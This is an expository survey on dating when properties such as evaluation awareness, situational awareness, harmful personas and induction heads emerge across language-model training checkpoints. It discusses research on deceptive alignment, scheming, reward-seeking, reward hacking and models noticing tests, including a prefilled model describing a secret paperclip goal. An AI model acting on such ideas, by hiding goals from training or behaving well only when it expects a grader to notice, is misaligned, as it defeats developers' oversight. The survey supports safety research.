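# Locating the onset of safety-relevant properties across pretraining checkpoints

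## Training stages, saved checkpoints and the properties being dated

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes over weeks or months. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, partly so that they can resume training after a crash. Each copy, or checkpoint, is a working model, so researchers can run the same test on successive checkpoints and see where the results change. They have used this method to study how models acquire words and grammar, and now also use it to study properties that matter to safety, such as whether a model can identify what it is, tell a test from real use, take on a malicious character, or report on its own internal states.

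Safety testing gives one reason to date when a property emerges. Some current models remark in their written reasoning that a prompt looks like an evaluation, and OpenAI reports that this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, studied when it begins in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, only about 1.2% of the model's chains of thought mentioned a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the same model family and found that the base model, the version before developers turn it into an assistant, already had an internal signal separating test prompts from ordinary ones. These results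 can both be right because the first study measured what the model wrote and the second measured its internal activity.

### How Olmo 3 is trained

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for two sizes of model, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights (7B and 32B). The unit in the table is tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last three rows describe the "Think" version, which reasons in writing before it answers.

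| Stage | Material | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected maths, code, questions and answers, instructions, reasoning | 100 billion tokens | Two runs of 100 billion, merged |
| Long-context extension | Long documents plus midtraining data | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example responses | 2.27 million examples | 2.25 million examples |
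| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected response | 150,000 pairs | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Prompts whose answers a program or another model scores | About 105,000 prompts | About 105,000 prompts |

About three quarters of the pretraining text comes from web pages collected up to the end of 2024, late enough to include plenty of writing about chatbots and how people test them. The developers kept structured task data, such as chat transcripts and question-answer pairs, out of this stage.

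Midtraining uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but on different text. Roughly 6% of the midtraining mix is instruction data and another 8% is reasoning traces, many of them written by other companies' models. The long-context stage then trains the model to handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens, and about two thirds of its data comes from the midtraining mix. The released base model has been through all three stages, so a property that a study reports as "already present at Base" may have come from trillions of tokens of ordinary web text, or from a much smaller amount of text in which an AI system reasons aloud and follows instructions. Distinguishing between these sources requires checkpoints from within pretraining.

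The remaining stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR, make up post-training. In SFT the model learns to imitate example responses, which for Olmo 3 Think came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Only 290 of the 2.27 million examples concern Olmo's own identity. DPO then raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The preferred responses came from a 32B Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6B Qwen 3 model, so they differ mostly in reasoning quality. In RLVR the model writes its own answers, a checking program or a judge model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developers first stopped the 32B run after 750 steps. They later continued it to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1, so researchers can compare two models that differ only in the amount of reinforcement learning. Another variant, RL-Zero,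 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the 7B model's pretraining tokens. Dating properties by the fraction of all training tokens would compress post-training into the last 1% of the scale, which is one reason studies usually treat the stages separately.

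### Which checkpoints are public

Ettinger and colleagues released all of Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints. For the 7B model, these are about 4 billion tokens apart, or one for every 0.07% of pretraining. Apertus, an 8B multilingual model from Swiss institutions, also has public checkpoints, but they are about 210 billion tokens apart. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports usable internal directions for several character traits within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. An event that early in Apertus's pretraining would fall within a single gap between checkpoints.

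Two older model families also have public checkpoints. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, includes checkpoints from the first 1% of training, and its models are small enough to study with little compute. Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, also has a long series. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses 25 pretraining checkpoints of the 7B model, the last at 3.9 trillion tokens, and 12 more from midtraining. Few studies test every available checkpoint. *How2Everything* (2026), for instance, covers eight pretraining checkpoints for each of two Olmo 2 sizes. Gaps in published curves are therefore often due to researchers' limited budgets rather than a lack of checkpoints.

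Coverage of post-training is patchier. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) follows Olmo 3 7B Think through 13 intermediate RLVR checkpoints. DPO has only one released checkpoint, so nobody can tell whether a change during DPO was gradual or sudden. Outside researchers made their own series for the start of SFT. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* is a rerun of the first 100 steps of the 32B recipe, with weights saved every 25 steps.

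Frontier laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish intermediate checkpoints of their leading models. Many companies that do release weights release only the finished model, and Qwen 3 32B does not have a public base model. For frontier models, outsiders get only an occasional sentence about changes during training. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 as reporting that spoken awareness of evaluation increased over the course of training. Almost all the detailed evidence on onsets therefore comes from open models of 32B parameters or fewer. Bharadwaj and Kirk say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to frontier models, which are trained quite differently.

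### The properties

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. A model shows it by reasoning, "I am a language model, and this looks like a safety test." Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard in *Taken out of context*. The model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like itself, be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and have self-locating knowledge, meaning that it applies what it knows to itself. They illustrate the third condition with an actor with amnesia who reads a newspaper story about himself. He learns that the actor in the story needs daily medication, but he won't look for the medicine until he realises that he might be that actor. A base model could likewise have learned a great deal about language models without applying any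 of it to itself.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, as when it writes halfway through its reasoning that a request is probably a trap set by evaluators. Usage of the term varies. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as recognising whether one is under evaluation or in real use and adjusting one's behaviour accordingly. These two abilities could appear at different times, so for dating it is better to use the term only for representing or saying that a test is under way, and to treat any change in behaviour separately.

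*Out-of-context reasoning* means drawing conclusions from facts the model learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements about invented chatbots, including that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. A model that replies in German has combined the two facts, although the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German. Berglund and colleagues treat this ability as a building block of situational awareness, because a model facing an unfamiliar safety test would have to recall, without any reminder, what it had read about such tests.

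A *persona* is a character or disposition that a model can express in its responses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues illustrate the "evil" persona with a question about a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, to which the evil response is to keep the money and return the wallet empty. They point out that the term has no precise definition and that researchers use "persona", "trait", "role" and "character" more or less interchangeably. In practice, researchers define a persona with a written description and a scoring rubric.

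### Three things with separate dates

Any of these properties can be present in a checkpoint in three ways. An *internal structure* is a pattern in the model's activity that tracks the property, whether or not it affects the output. A *latent capability* is one that prompting, light fine-tuning or direct intervention on the model's activity can draw out. *Unprompted behaviour* appears without any such help. Each has its own onset, roughly the first checkpoint from which a chosen measure stays above a chosen threshold.

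The clearest demonstration that the dates can differ comes from grammar. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model turns its internal state into a word. After the last layer, the model has a list of numbers *h*, its hidden state. It also has a list *w* for each word in the vocabulary, and the word's score is the dot product *h · w*. Together, the word lists form the readout, which the model also has to learn during training. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at training step 1,000 scores the wrong verb, "is", above "are". When He and colleagues applied the final checkpoint's readout to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher. A simple classifier applied directly to such hidden states can also identify whether the subject is singular or plural. So by step 1,000 the structure exists and an intervention can draw out the right answer, but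 the model still gets it wrong on its own.

All three dates can differ. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, the hidden states encoded the subject's grammatical number before the model's own readout, or the readout of any intermediate checkpoint, expressed it. Researchers who used only those intermediate readouts would date the structure first and the latent capability later, and the unaided behaviour could come later still. If they also used the final readout, they might date the latent capability earlier. That date always depends on how hard the experimenters tried to elicit the ability, and a failure to elicit it shows only that one method failed.

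### Probes, AUROC, cosine similarity and steering

At every layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from these activations. The simplest kind uses a single direction *v* in the space of activations and gives a prompt with activations *a* the score *a · v*. To find a direction for evaluation awareness, Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025). Each pair presents the same task, once as if from a real user and once as if from an evaluator. They took the average difference between the activations as the direction, then tested the probe on new material by comparing its scores on prompts from an honesty benchmark with its scores on real ChatGPT conversations.

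*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such scores separate two groups, without needing a cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best layer's AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models that Heidari and colleagues tested, and at every stage of Olmo 3 from Base onwards. Picking the best of many layers inflates any probe's score, so they compared the result with random directions. It is harder to rule out the effect of other differences between benchmark questions and real chats, such as topic, style and length. The matched pairs reduce the risk that the probe has picked up on one of these, but the two groups being compared still differ in all three.

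*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two directions *u* and *v*, computed as *u · v* divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space this large almost always have a similarity near 0. Comparing the probe directions from successive checkpoints shows whether a structure has moved. In Olmo 3, the directions after SFT, DPO and RLVR are nearly identical (at least 0.998), while their similarity to the base model's direction is 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B. SFT therefore seems to have rotated an existing direction, which later stages barely changed.

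A good probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what can be concluded from presence alone. The usual next step is *steering*, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing and checks whether the text changes. The typical size of activations grows and shrinks a good deal over training, so a fixed push could look weak at one checkpoint and overwhelming at another for that reason alone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore scale the push to the average size of the activations in the model they are steering. Too strong a push also breaks the model. Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from one of their models at some settings.

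In their study of the 7B model, the probe already works at Base, and steering at Base makes the model more likely to mention a test. Without steering, 0.5% of the base model's responses to the honesty benchmark showed any sign that it was aware of being tested, against 3.7% after SFT. The internal structure and the latent capability are therefore both present by the first checkpoint, while most of the spoken behaviour appears later. Four checkpoints are too few to tell whether structure and capability appeared together or at different points in the six trillion tokens before Base. Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were also hardly more likely to make the model say it was being tested.

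### What a date is good for

An audit of a base model cannot detect a property that first appears in SFT, so a clean result at the end of pretraining is weak evidence about the assistant built on that model. If the property appears during pretraining and survives later training, researchers can study it in the base model and expect much of what they learn to hold for the models trained from it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give this as a main reason for tracing personas back through training.

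An audit of the final model may detect a property but miss how it arose. The remedy depends on the origin, so filtering web text will not remove a habit that the model copied from its fine-tuning examples. When Bharadwaj and Kirk saw that mentions of testing were already common during SFT, they checked the SFT data and found that many of the example responses included remarks about being in a test. Berglund and colleagues suggest that situational awareness acquired in fine-tuning may be easier for humans to control than awareness that emerges in pretraining, and so less dangerous.

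## Theoretical predictions about when these properties appear

### Situational awareness from text about language models

Berglund and colleagues argue from three premises that a model could become situationally aware during pretraining, before anyone trains it to be an assistant. First, pretraining text includes papers, textbooks, code and tweets about language models, some of which explain how developers train and test them. Second, larger models form more detailed internal models of the world the text describes, and these would come to include earlier language models, the companies behind them and the hardware they run on. Third, such an internal model would be more accurate if it also included which language model it belongs to and who made that language model.

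The third premise is the weakest. People wrote most of the text in pretraining, and Berglund and colleagues accept that self-locating knowledge might not help a model predict it at all, though they think it could. This knowledge seems most likely to help with chatbot-written text, because a model could use what it knows about itself to predict what a similar system would write. Olmo 3's midtraining data contains a lot of such text, so the argument may fit midtraining better than the trillions of tokens before it.

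The other candidate source is fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards are based on people's ratings, and a model is rewarded for accurate statements about itself. But fine-tuning uses little data and often penalises drifting far from the starting model, so Berglund and colleagues doubted that models learn much new knowledge from it. They were uncertain which stage would matter more. In 2023 they believed that base models at the level of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had weak situational awareness at best and could neither recognise their stage of development nor apply what they knew to themselves.

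If the argument is right, the parts of situational awareness should appear in order across a checkpoint series. Factual knowledge about language models should grow first, roughly in step with how much the model has read about them. Self-locating knowledge should appear later in pretraining, or not during pretraining at all. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The persona selection model* describes a model between these stages, which has a fair amount of self-knowledge from its training data but doesn't locate itself unless a prompt induces it to. Larger models should get further through this sequence than smaller ones. Berglund and colleagues found that out-of-context reasoning improves with size, but they fine-tuned finished base models, so their experiments don't show when any of these properties appear during pretraining.

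Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, give a reason to expect a later onset. Facts about tests are of little use to a model that can't draw conclusions from them. A model might have learned that safety evaluations involve increasingly sensitive questions, and infer from a conversation that follows this pattern that it is probably in an evaluation. If it has also learned that developers retrain models that fail, it can infer that failure might lead to its own modification. Models that reason better can build longer chains of such inferences. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that any general improvement in a model's reasoning about the outside world also improves its reasoning about itself, because the same rules of inference apply to both.

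That last step holds in logic but may not hold for networks. The proof assumes that a model that learns to reason well about algebra will apply the skill to its own situation, and it may not. The argument still makes the testable prediction that situational awareness should rise when reasoning traces enter the data (in midtraining, for Olmo 3) and again during reasoning-heavy post-training. Sahoo and colleagues also point out that RLHF can penalise a model for saying that it is in a test, but not for knowing it. A drop in stated awareness after post-training would therefore be weak evidence that the model had lost the awareness.

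### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how an assistant's character forms, an account they say many others had discussed before. To predict a novel, a speech or a forum argument, a model has to represent what the people in it believe and want. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and fictional AIs. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

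On this view, a training example works as evidence about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give response *y* to prompt *x*, and predict that training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character. Bayes' rule is one way to write this down:

P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(character) × P(*y* | *x*, character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. Suppose also that, when asked for ordinary code, a malicious programmer writes insecure code 90% of the time and a well-meaning one 5% of the time. One example of insecure code then raises the probability of malice to about 15%, and a second raises it to about 77%. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts expressing a wish to harm humans, and why the effect goes away when the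 training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A well-meaning programmer would comply with that request too, so the response is no longer evidence of malice.

The examples can make a malicious character more likely only if its starting probability is above zero, which requires the model to have already learned to represent such a character. The persona selection model therefore implies that harmful dispositions should already exist in base models, as internal structures and as latent capabilities. This doesn't mean a base model will behave badly unprompted, because the character that appears depends on the text the model is continuing.

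A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features, usually still works on a post-trained model when it was trained on the base version. Features that respond to sycophancy or secrecy in human writing also produce those behaviours in the Assistant when researchers inject them into its activations. This is good evidence that post-training reuses existing concepts, but it doesn't show how early they formed.

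When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Nothing in post-training would plausibly reward that goal, so it must come from pretraining text. However, the opening words had already supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the result shows where the content came from but is little evidence of how readily the model would take on such a character unaided.

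Directions for harmful traits should be readable and steerable by the end of pretraining and should still work after post-training. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that are correlated in pretraining data, so traits that go together in human writing should have related directions in the base model. Neither prediction specifies when during pretraining these directions should appear.

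A harmful disposition with no precursor in the base model would be evidence against the theory, or at least against its strongest version. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is. On one view they describe, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no aims of its own. On another, the network has its own agency and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. If the second view is even partly right, some dispositions may not belong to any character in the text, and searching base models for personas could miss them.

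### The order of understanding and goals

Other work focuses more on the order in which properties appear than on when each one appears. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term deceptive alignment for a model that behaves as its developers want during training in order to protect a different goal from modification. For this to happen, they argued, the model must have a goal that extends beyond the next update to its weights, understand that training is selecting for some objective, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually, for example when training stops.

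The argument about order assumes that a model's early goals only approximate the intended ones. Further training would ordinarily correct them. But once a model with a long-term goal understands how training works, it has a reason to perform well whatever that goal is, because poor performance would lead training to change the goal. Its behaviour then earns high reward even if the goal is wrong, so training does little to correct the goal. An error that was present when the model gained this understanding can therefore persist.

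In the opposite order, goals settle before the model knows anything about its training. It then has no reason to hide a bad goal, so developers can see the resulting behaviour and train against it. If they succeed, later understanding does little damage, since the goal the model might protect is the one they intended. If they fail, the model still has the bad goal when it becomes able to protect it. The timing of situational awareness is so important to this argument because a later onset gives developers more time to find errors.

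Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) adds a route in which a model has to understand training before it develops a bad goal. Such a model might acquire a long-term goal *because* having one motivates it to score well. On this route, an audit from before the model understood its training would find no bad goal, because none would exist yet.

These predictions assume that goals settle at some point in training. Carlsmith gives two reasons to doubt this. Training keeps adjusting the weights even when a model performs well, so its goals may drift even if it acts to protect them. A model may also have a mix of drives triggered by different situations, with no single goal behind them. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes a way of describing models that fits this second possibility. It describes a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the model that influences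 its actions. Particular contexts can activate a pattern, and training gradually increases or decreases its influence. If goals are described this way, the date assigned to their onset depends on how much influence the researcher requires before counting a goal as present.

The persona selection model complicates these predictions further, because a base model can simulate thousands of characters with different goals, and it isn't clear that any of those goals are the model's own. The Assistant's goals take shape mostly in post-training. If Berglund and colleagues are right that much of a model's knowledge about training comes from pretraining, then nearly every current model would understand training before it acquired the Assistant's goals. This order may be less dangerous than it sounds, because the knowledge may not yet be self-locating, and a model that doesn't apply what it knows to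 itself has no reason to protect any goals.

To test the argument, researchers would need to date both self-locating knowledge and the stability of goals in the same checkpoint series. Goal stability is much harder to date, but one possible measure is how much fine-tuning it takes to change a model's choices across many unrelated situations. If self-locating knowledge comes first and the argument holds, further training should improve behaviour more in situations that look like training than in ones that don't. Good behaviour in tests isn't enough to distinguish a model with the intended goal from a deceptively aligned one, because both would show it.

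### Selection during reinforcement learning

A disposition may arise in pretraining without becoming common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) examines which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring those pressures, and tests it on several models and training pipelines. One of its predictions is that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

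The basic mathematics of traits spreading is easiest to see in a separate paper from Cambridge. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each prompt and response a score *s* for how much of a trait it shows, so the model's trait level *T* is the average of *s* over everything it might write. A training step changes the probability of each response by some factor *ω*, the new probability divided by the old one. The new trait level is therefore the old average of *ω* times the new score. Since *ω* averages exactly 1, subtracting the old trait level gives

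Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* · Δ*s*]

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes between generations. The first term, the covariance, is selection: the trait spreads if responses that show it gain probability. The second term covers changes in the score of the same response. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, such as flattery, because the score doesn't depend on which checkpoint wrote the response. It may not be zero for an internal trait, because the relevant direction in the model's activations can move. Soubki and colleagues prevented such movement by freezing the layers up to the one they were measuring.

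For example, suppose 20% of responses show a trait and one step multiplies their probability by 1.2. The probability of the other 80% must then be multiplied by 0.95 to keep the total at 1. The covariance is 0.04, so the trait rises from 20% to 24%, which can happen even if the reward isn't defined in terms of the trait.

Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this with a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely tracked the change, as expected of an identity. It requires the probabilities from the next checkpoint, so it can account for a change only after it has happened.

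A forecast needs a theory of which traits will correlate with reward, which depends partly on how varied the training tasks are. *Physics of RL*, a toy model published on LessWrong, compares behaviour that scores well without any thought of reward with reasoning about how to get reward. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) summarises the framework as saying that success strengthens both the skill used and the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations, and that the effect carries over to other tasks according to how similar they are. If a model receives 1,000 updates on a single task, a skill specific to that task benefits from all of them. If the same updates are spread evenly over 100 unrelated tasks, each specific skill benefits from only ten, while a strategy that carries over to every task still benefits from all 1,000.

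*Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out rare, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, roughly following a power law. The result depends on reward-seeking transferring between tasks better than local skills do. A commenter on the paper objected that arithmetic also generalises well, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. This seems right to me as a limit on the argument's scope, because the argument predicts the spread of any broadly useful reasoning, and reward-seeking is one candidate among several.

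Counting rigged tests across checkpoints would give the wrong date for the onset of reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means taking unintended actions that score highly. A well-known boat-racing agent learned to spin in circles for points, which was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward to reason about. A model that refrains from rigging a coding test only because it expects a grader to notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves exactly as intended. Meinke expects such a model to misbehave once it thinks no competent grader is watching.

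Reward-seeking also differs from deceptive alignment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as choosing actions that bring more reward in the current training episode. Such a model needs to know something about graders, but it doesn't need a long-term goal and has nothing to protect from later training.

Reinforcement learning can select only for traits that a model already shows. In the Price equation, a trait that appears in no response has zero covariance with reward, so selection can't spread it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motivations, since the reward evaluates only the ones the model tries out. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, therefore focuses on a model's state just before heavy reinforcement learning and describes "rich-get-richer"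 dynamics from there. Pretraining, midtraining and SFT would then set how often each trait appears at the start, and reinforcement learning would amplify some of these traits.

A low starting rate can make an onset look later and more sudden than its cause. If a trait begins in 0.1% of responses and each training step raises its odds by 5%, it reaches 10% of responses after about 97 steps and 50% after about 142. A researcher using a 10% threshold would put the onset near step 97, although training had been raising the odds at the same rate since the first step.

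The selection argument predicts that reasoning about graders will become more common during reinforcement learning, and faster when the tasks are more varied. Apollo Research and OpenAI have reported such an increase, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find one in Olmo 3.

### Predictions by stage

| Argument | Pretraining and midtraining | SFT and DPO | Reinforcement learning |
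|---|---|---|---|
| Text about language models | Knowledge of training and testing grows; self-location may follow, sooner in larger models | Model learns to describe itself; little new knowledge | Little new knowledge |
| Better reasoning | Awareness rises once reasoning traces enter the data | Rises with training on reasoning | Rises further |
| Persona selection | Harmful characters become readable and steerable | One character becomes dominant; existing directions persist | Refines the same character |
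| Order of onsets | Early understanding may precede settled goals | Flawed goals may survive behind good behaviour | Same, with less left for training to correct |
| Selection by reward | Sets the starting rate of each trait | Changes the starting rates | Traits that go with reward spread; varied tasks favour reward-seeking |

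## How an onset is measured, with induction heads as the worked case

To date a property, a researcher chooses a measure *m*, such as a probe's AUROC or the share of responses that mention a test, and a threshold *c* at which the property counts as present. After computing *m* at checkpoints *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ, the researcher takes the onset to be the first checkpoint *t*ₖ for which

*m*(*t*ⱼ) ≥ *c* for all *j* ≥ *k*

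The condition covers every later checkpoint so that one lucky score doesn't set the onset date. Since *m* was still below *c* at *t*ₖ₋₁, it crossed the threshold for good between *t*ₖ₋₁ and *t*ₖ, and the date can't be narrowed beyond that interval without more checkpoints. If the first checkpoint meets the condition, the interval starts at the beginning of training. If the last checkpoint fails, the run has no onset, though a longer run might have had one.

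### Induction heads

Suppose a story mentions a character called Velda Orrin, and two pages later the word "Velda" appears again. Even if the name never appeared in its training data, a model can predict "Orrin" by using what followed "Velda" the first time. Language models do this with *induction heads*. An attention head is a component that, at each token, picks out earlier tokens and brings forward information from them. An induction head picks out the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability the model gives to that token coming next.

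The induction head depends on another head. At first, the position of "Orrin" holds no information about the word before it, so a search for "Velda" would not find it. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer copies the identity of each token to the position after it. The induction head can then find the position of "Orrin" by searching for "Velda". Because the two heads work in sequence, a model normally needs at least two layers. The previous-token head has to form first, so researchers call it the precursor.

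To test for induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of *n* tokens twice in a row. The sequence has no meaning, so only copying helps with the second half. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use a prefix-matching score for each head:

(1/*n*) Σ α(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1), summed over *i* = *n* + 1, …, 2*n*

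Here α(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that the head at position *i* gives to position *j*. The score is 1 if the head always attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and close to 0 if it hardly ever does. This score measures an internal structure. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measures the behaviour with a copying advantage, which is how much better, in nats, the model predicts repeated material than new material. An advantage of 1 nat means that the model gives the right token about 2.7 times as much probability in repeated material as in new material.

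Howe ran these tests on five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights. At 1.07 billion tokens, the copying advantage was 0.022 nats and the best prefix-matching score was 0.019. At the next checkpoint, near 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage was 9.7 nats, a factor of about 16,000 in probability, and the best score was 0.93. With Howe's threshold of 2 nats, the onset of copying lies between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. Any threshold between 0.03 and 9 nats would give the same interval, so this onset is unusually easy to locate.

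The precursor's score was already 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, well above Howe's threshold of 0.10. In the five models, it crossed that threshold one to eight checkpoints before copying appeared. Pythia's first checkpoints are very close together (steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then 1,000), so even the longest lead covers less than 1% of the run. Howe found the same order in two generations of the OLMo family. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 had a previous-token head but no copying ability, and by 21 billion it had both.

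One Pythia model, the 70M, later lost much of the ability. Its prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Taking the first crossing of 0.5 as the onset would date the structure to the first 2.1 billion tokens, while the definition above would give it no onset unless the score recovered. Because some abilities vanish and return, the first crossing is worth reporting alongside the lasting one.

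### Why forecasting needs many runs

A precursor is a useful warning only if its timing in a particular run indicates when the ability will arrive in that run. The Pythia models can't show whether it does, because copying appeared between the same two checkpoints in all five. A forecast of "about 2 billion tokens" would have been right for each model without using the precursor.

Aoyama and colleagues explain why the dates coincide. They trained small models with many combinations of batch size *B* (sequences per update) and context size *C* (tokens per sequence), and found that induction heads begin to form after roughly

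*N* = 570,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

tokens, whatever the size of the model. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. Pythia models all use *B* = 1,024 and *C* = 2,048, which gives about 0.8 billion tokens. This is a little earlier than Howe's interval, perhaps because Aoyama and colleagues date the point where the score starts to rise and Howe dates the crossing of a threshold.

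The formula gives the same onset date for every run with the same settings, so studying the remaining differences takes several runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the initial weights. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only the seed. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the runs developed the precursor in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977). The precursor gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting a change already in progress.

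Howe then built a language in which previous-token heads are useful for something other than copying. The precursor still crossed its threshold in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Combining the precursor with an early rise in copying behaviour removed these false alarms. A structure that an ability depends on can form for unrelated reasons, and the same could be true of an internal direction for evaluation awareness or a persona.

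### Scores that make gradual change look sudden

Few properties change as abruptly as copying does in Pythia. When a property changes more slowly, the choice of score can shift its measured onset considerably. The main dispute about the effect of scoring began with comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that the apparent jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers.

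The same argument applies to training time. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if all *L* tokens are right. If errors are independent, accuracy is about *p*^*L*. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on five-token answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. With a threshold of 50% accuracy, a one-token test would put the onset where *p* = 0.5, and a five-token test would put it where *p* = 0.87. If *p* is rising slowly, those two points could be hundreds of billions of training tokens apart.

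Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions, since a test with 100 questions can't reliably detect a success rate of 0.2%, and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were above chance.

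The remedy is to record a continuous score and use enough test items. In one of Aoyama and colleagues' training runs on induction heads, copying accuracy rose slightly later than the continuous measures did. Accuracy counts only the model's top-ranked token, so the right token can climb from 50,257th place to second without changing it.

Continuous scores can mislead too. *BIG-Bench* researchers had found that the probability of the correct option improved smoothly, but *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a multiple-choice score should reflect whether the model can tell correct options from incorrect ones. It makes a similar objection to the Brier score used by Schaeffer and colleagues, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability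 on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores much better, at 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the dispute is partly about what a score means for mastery of the task, as well as its mathematical form. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still jumps after the change of metric.

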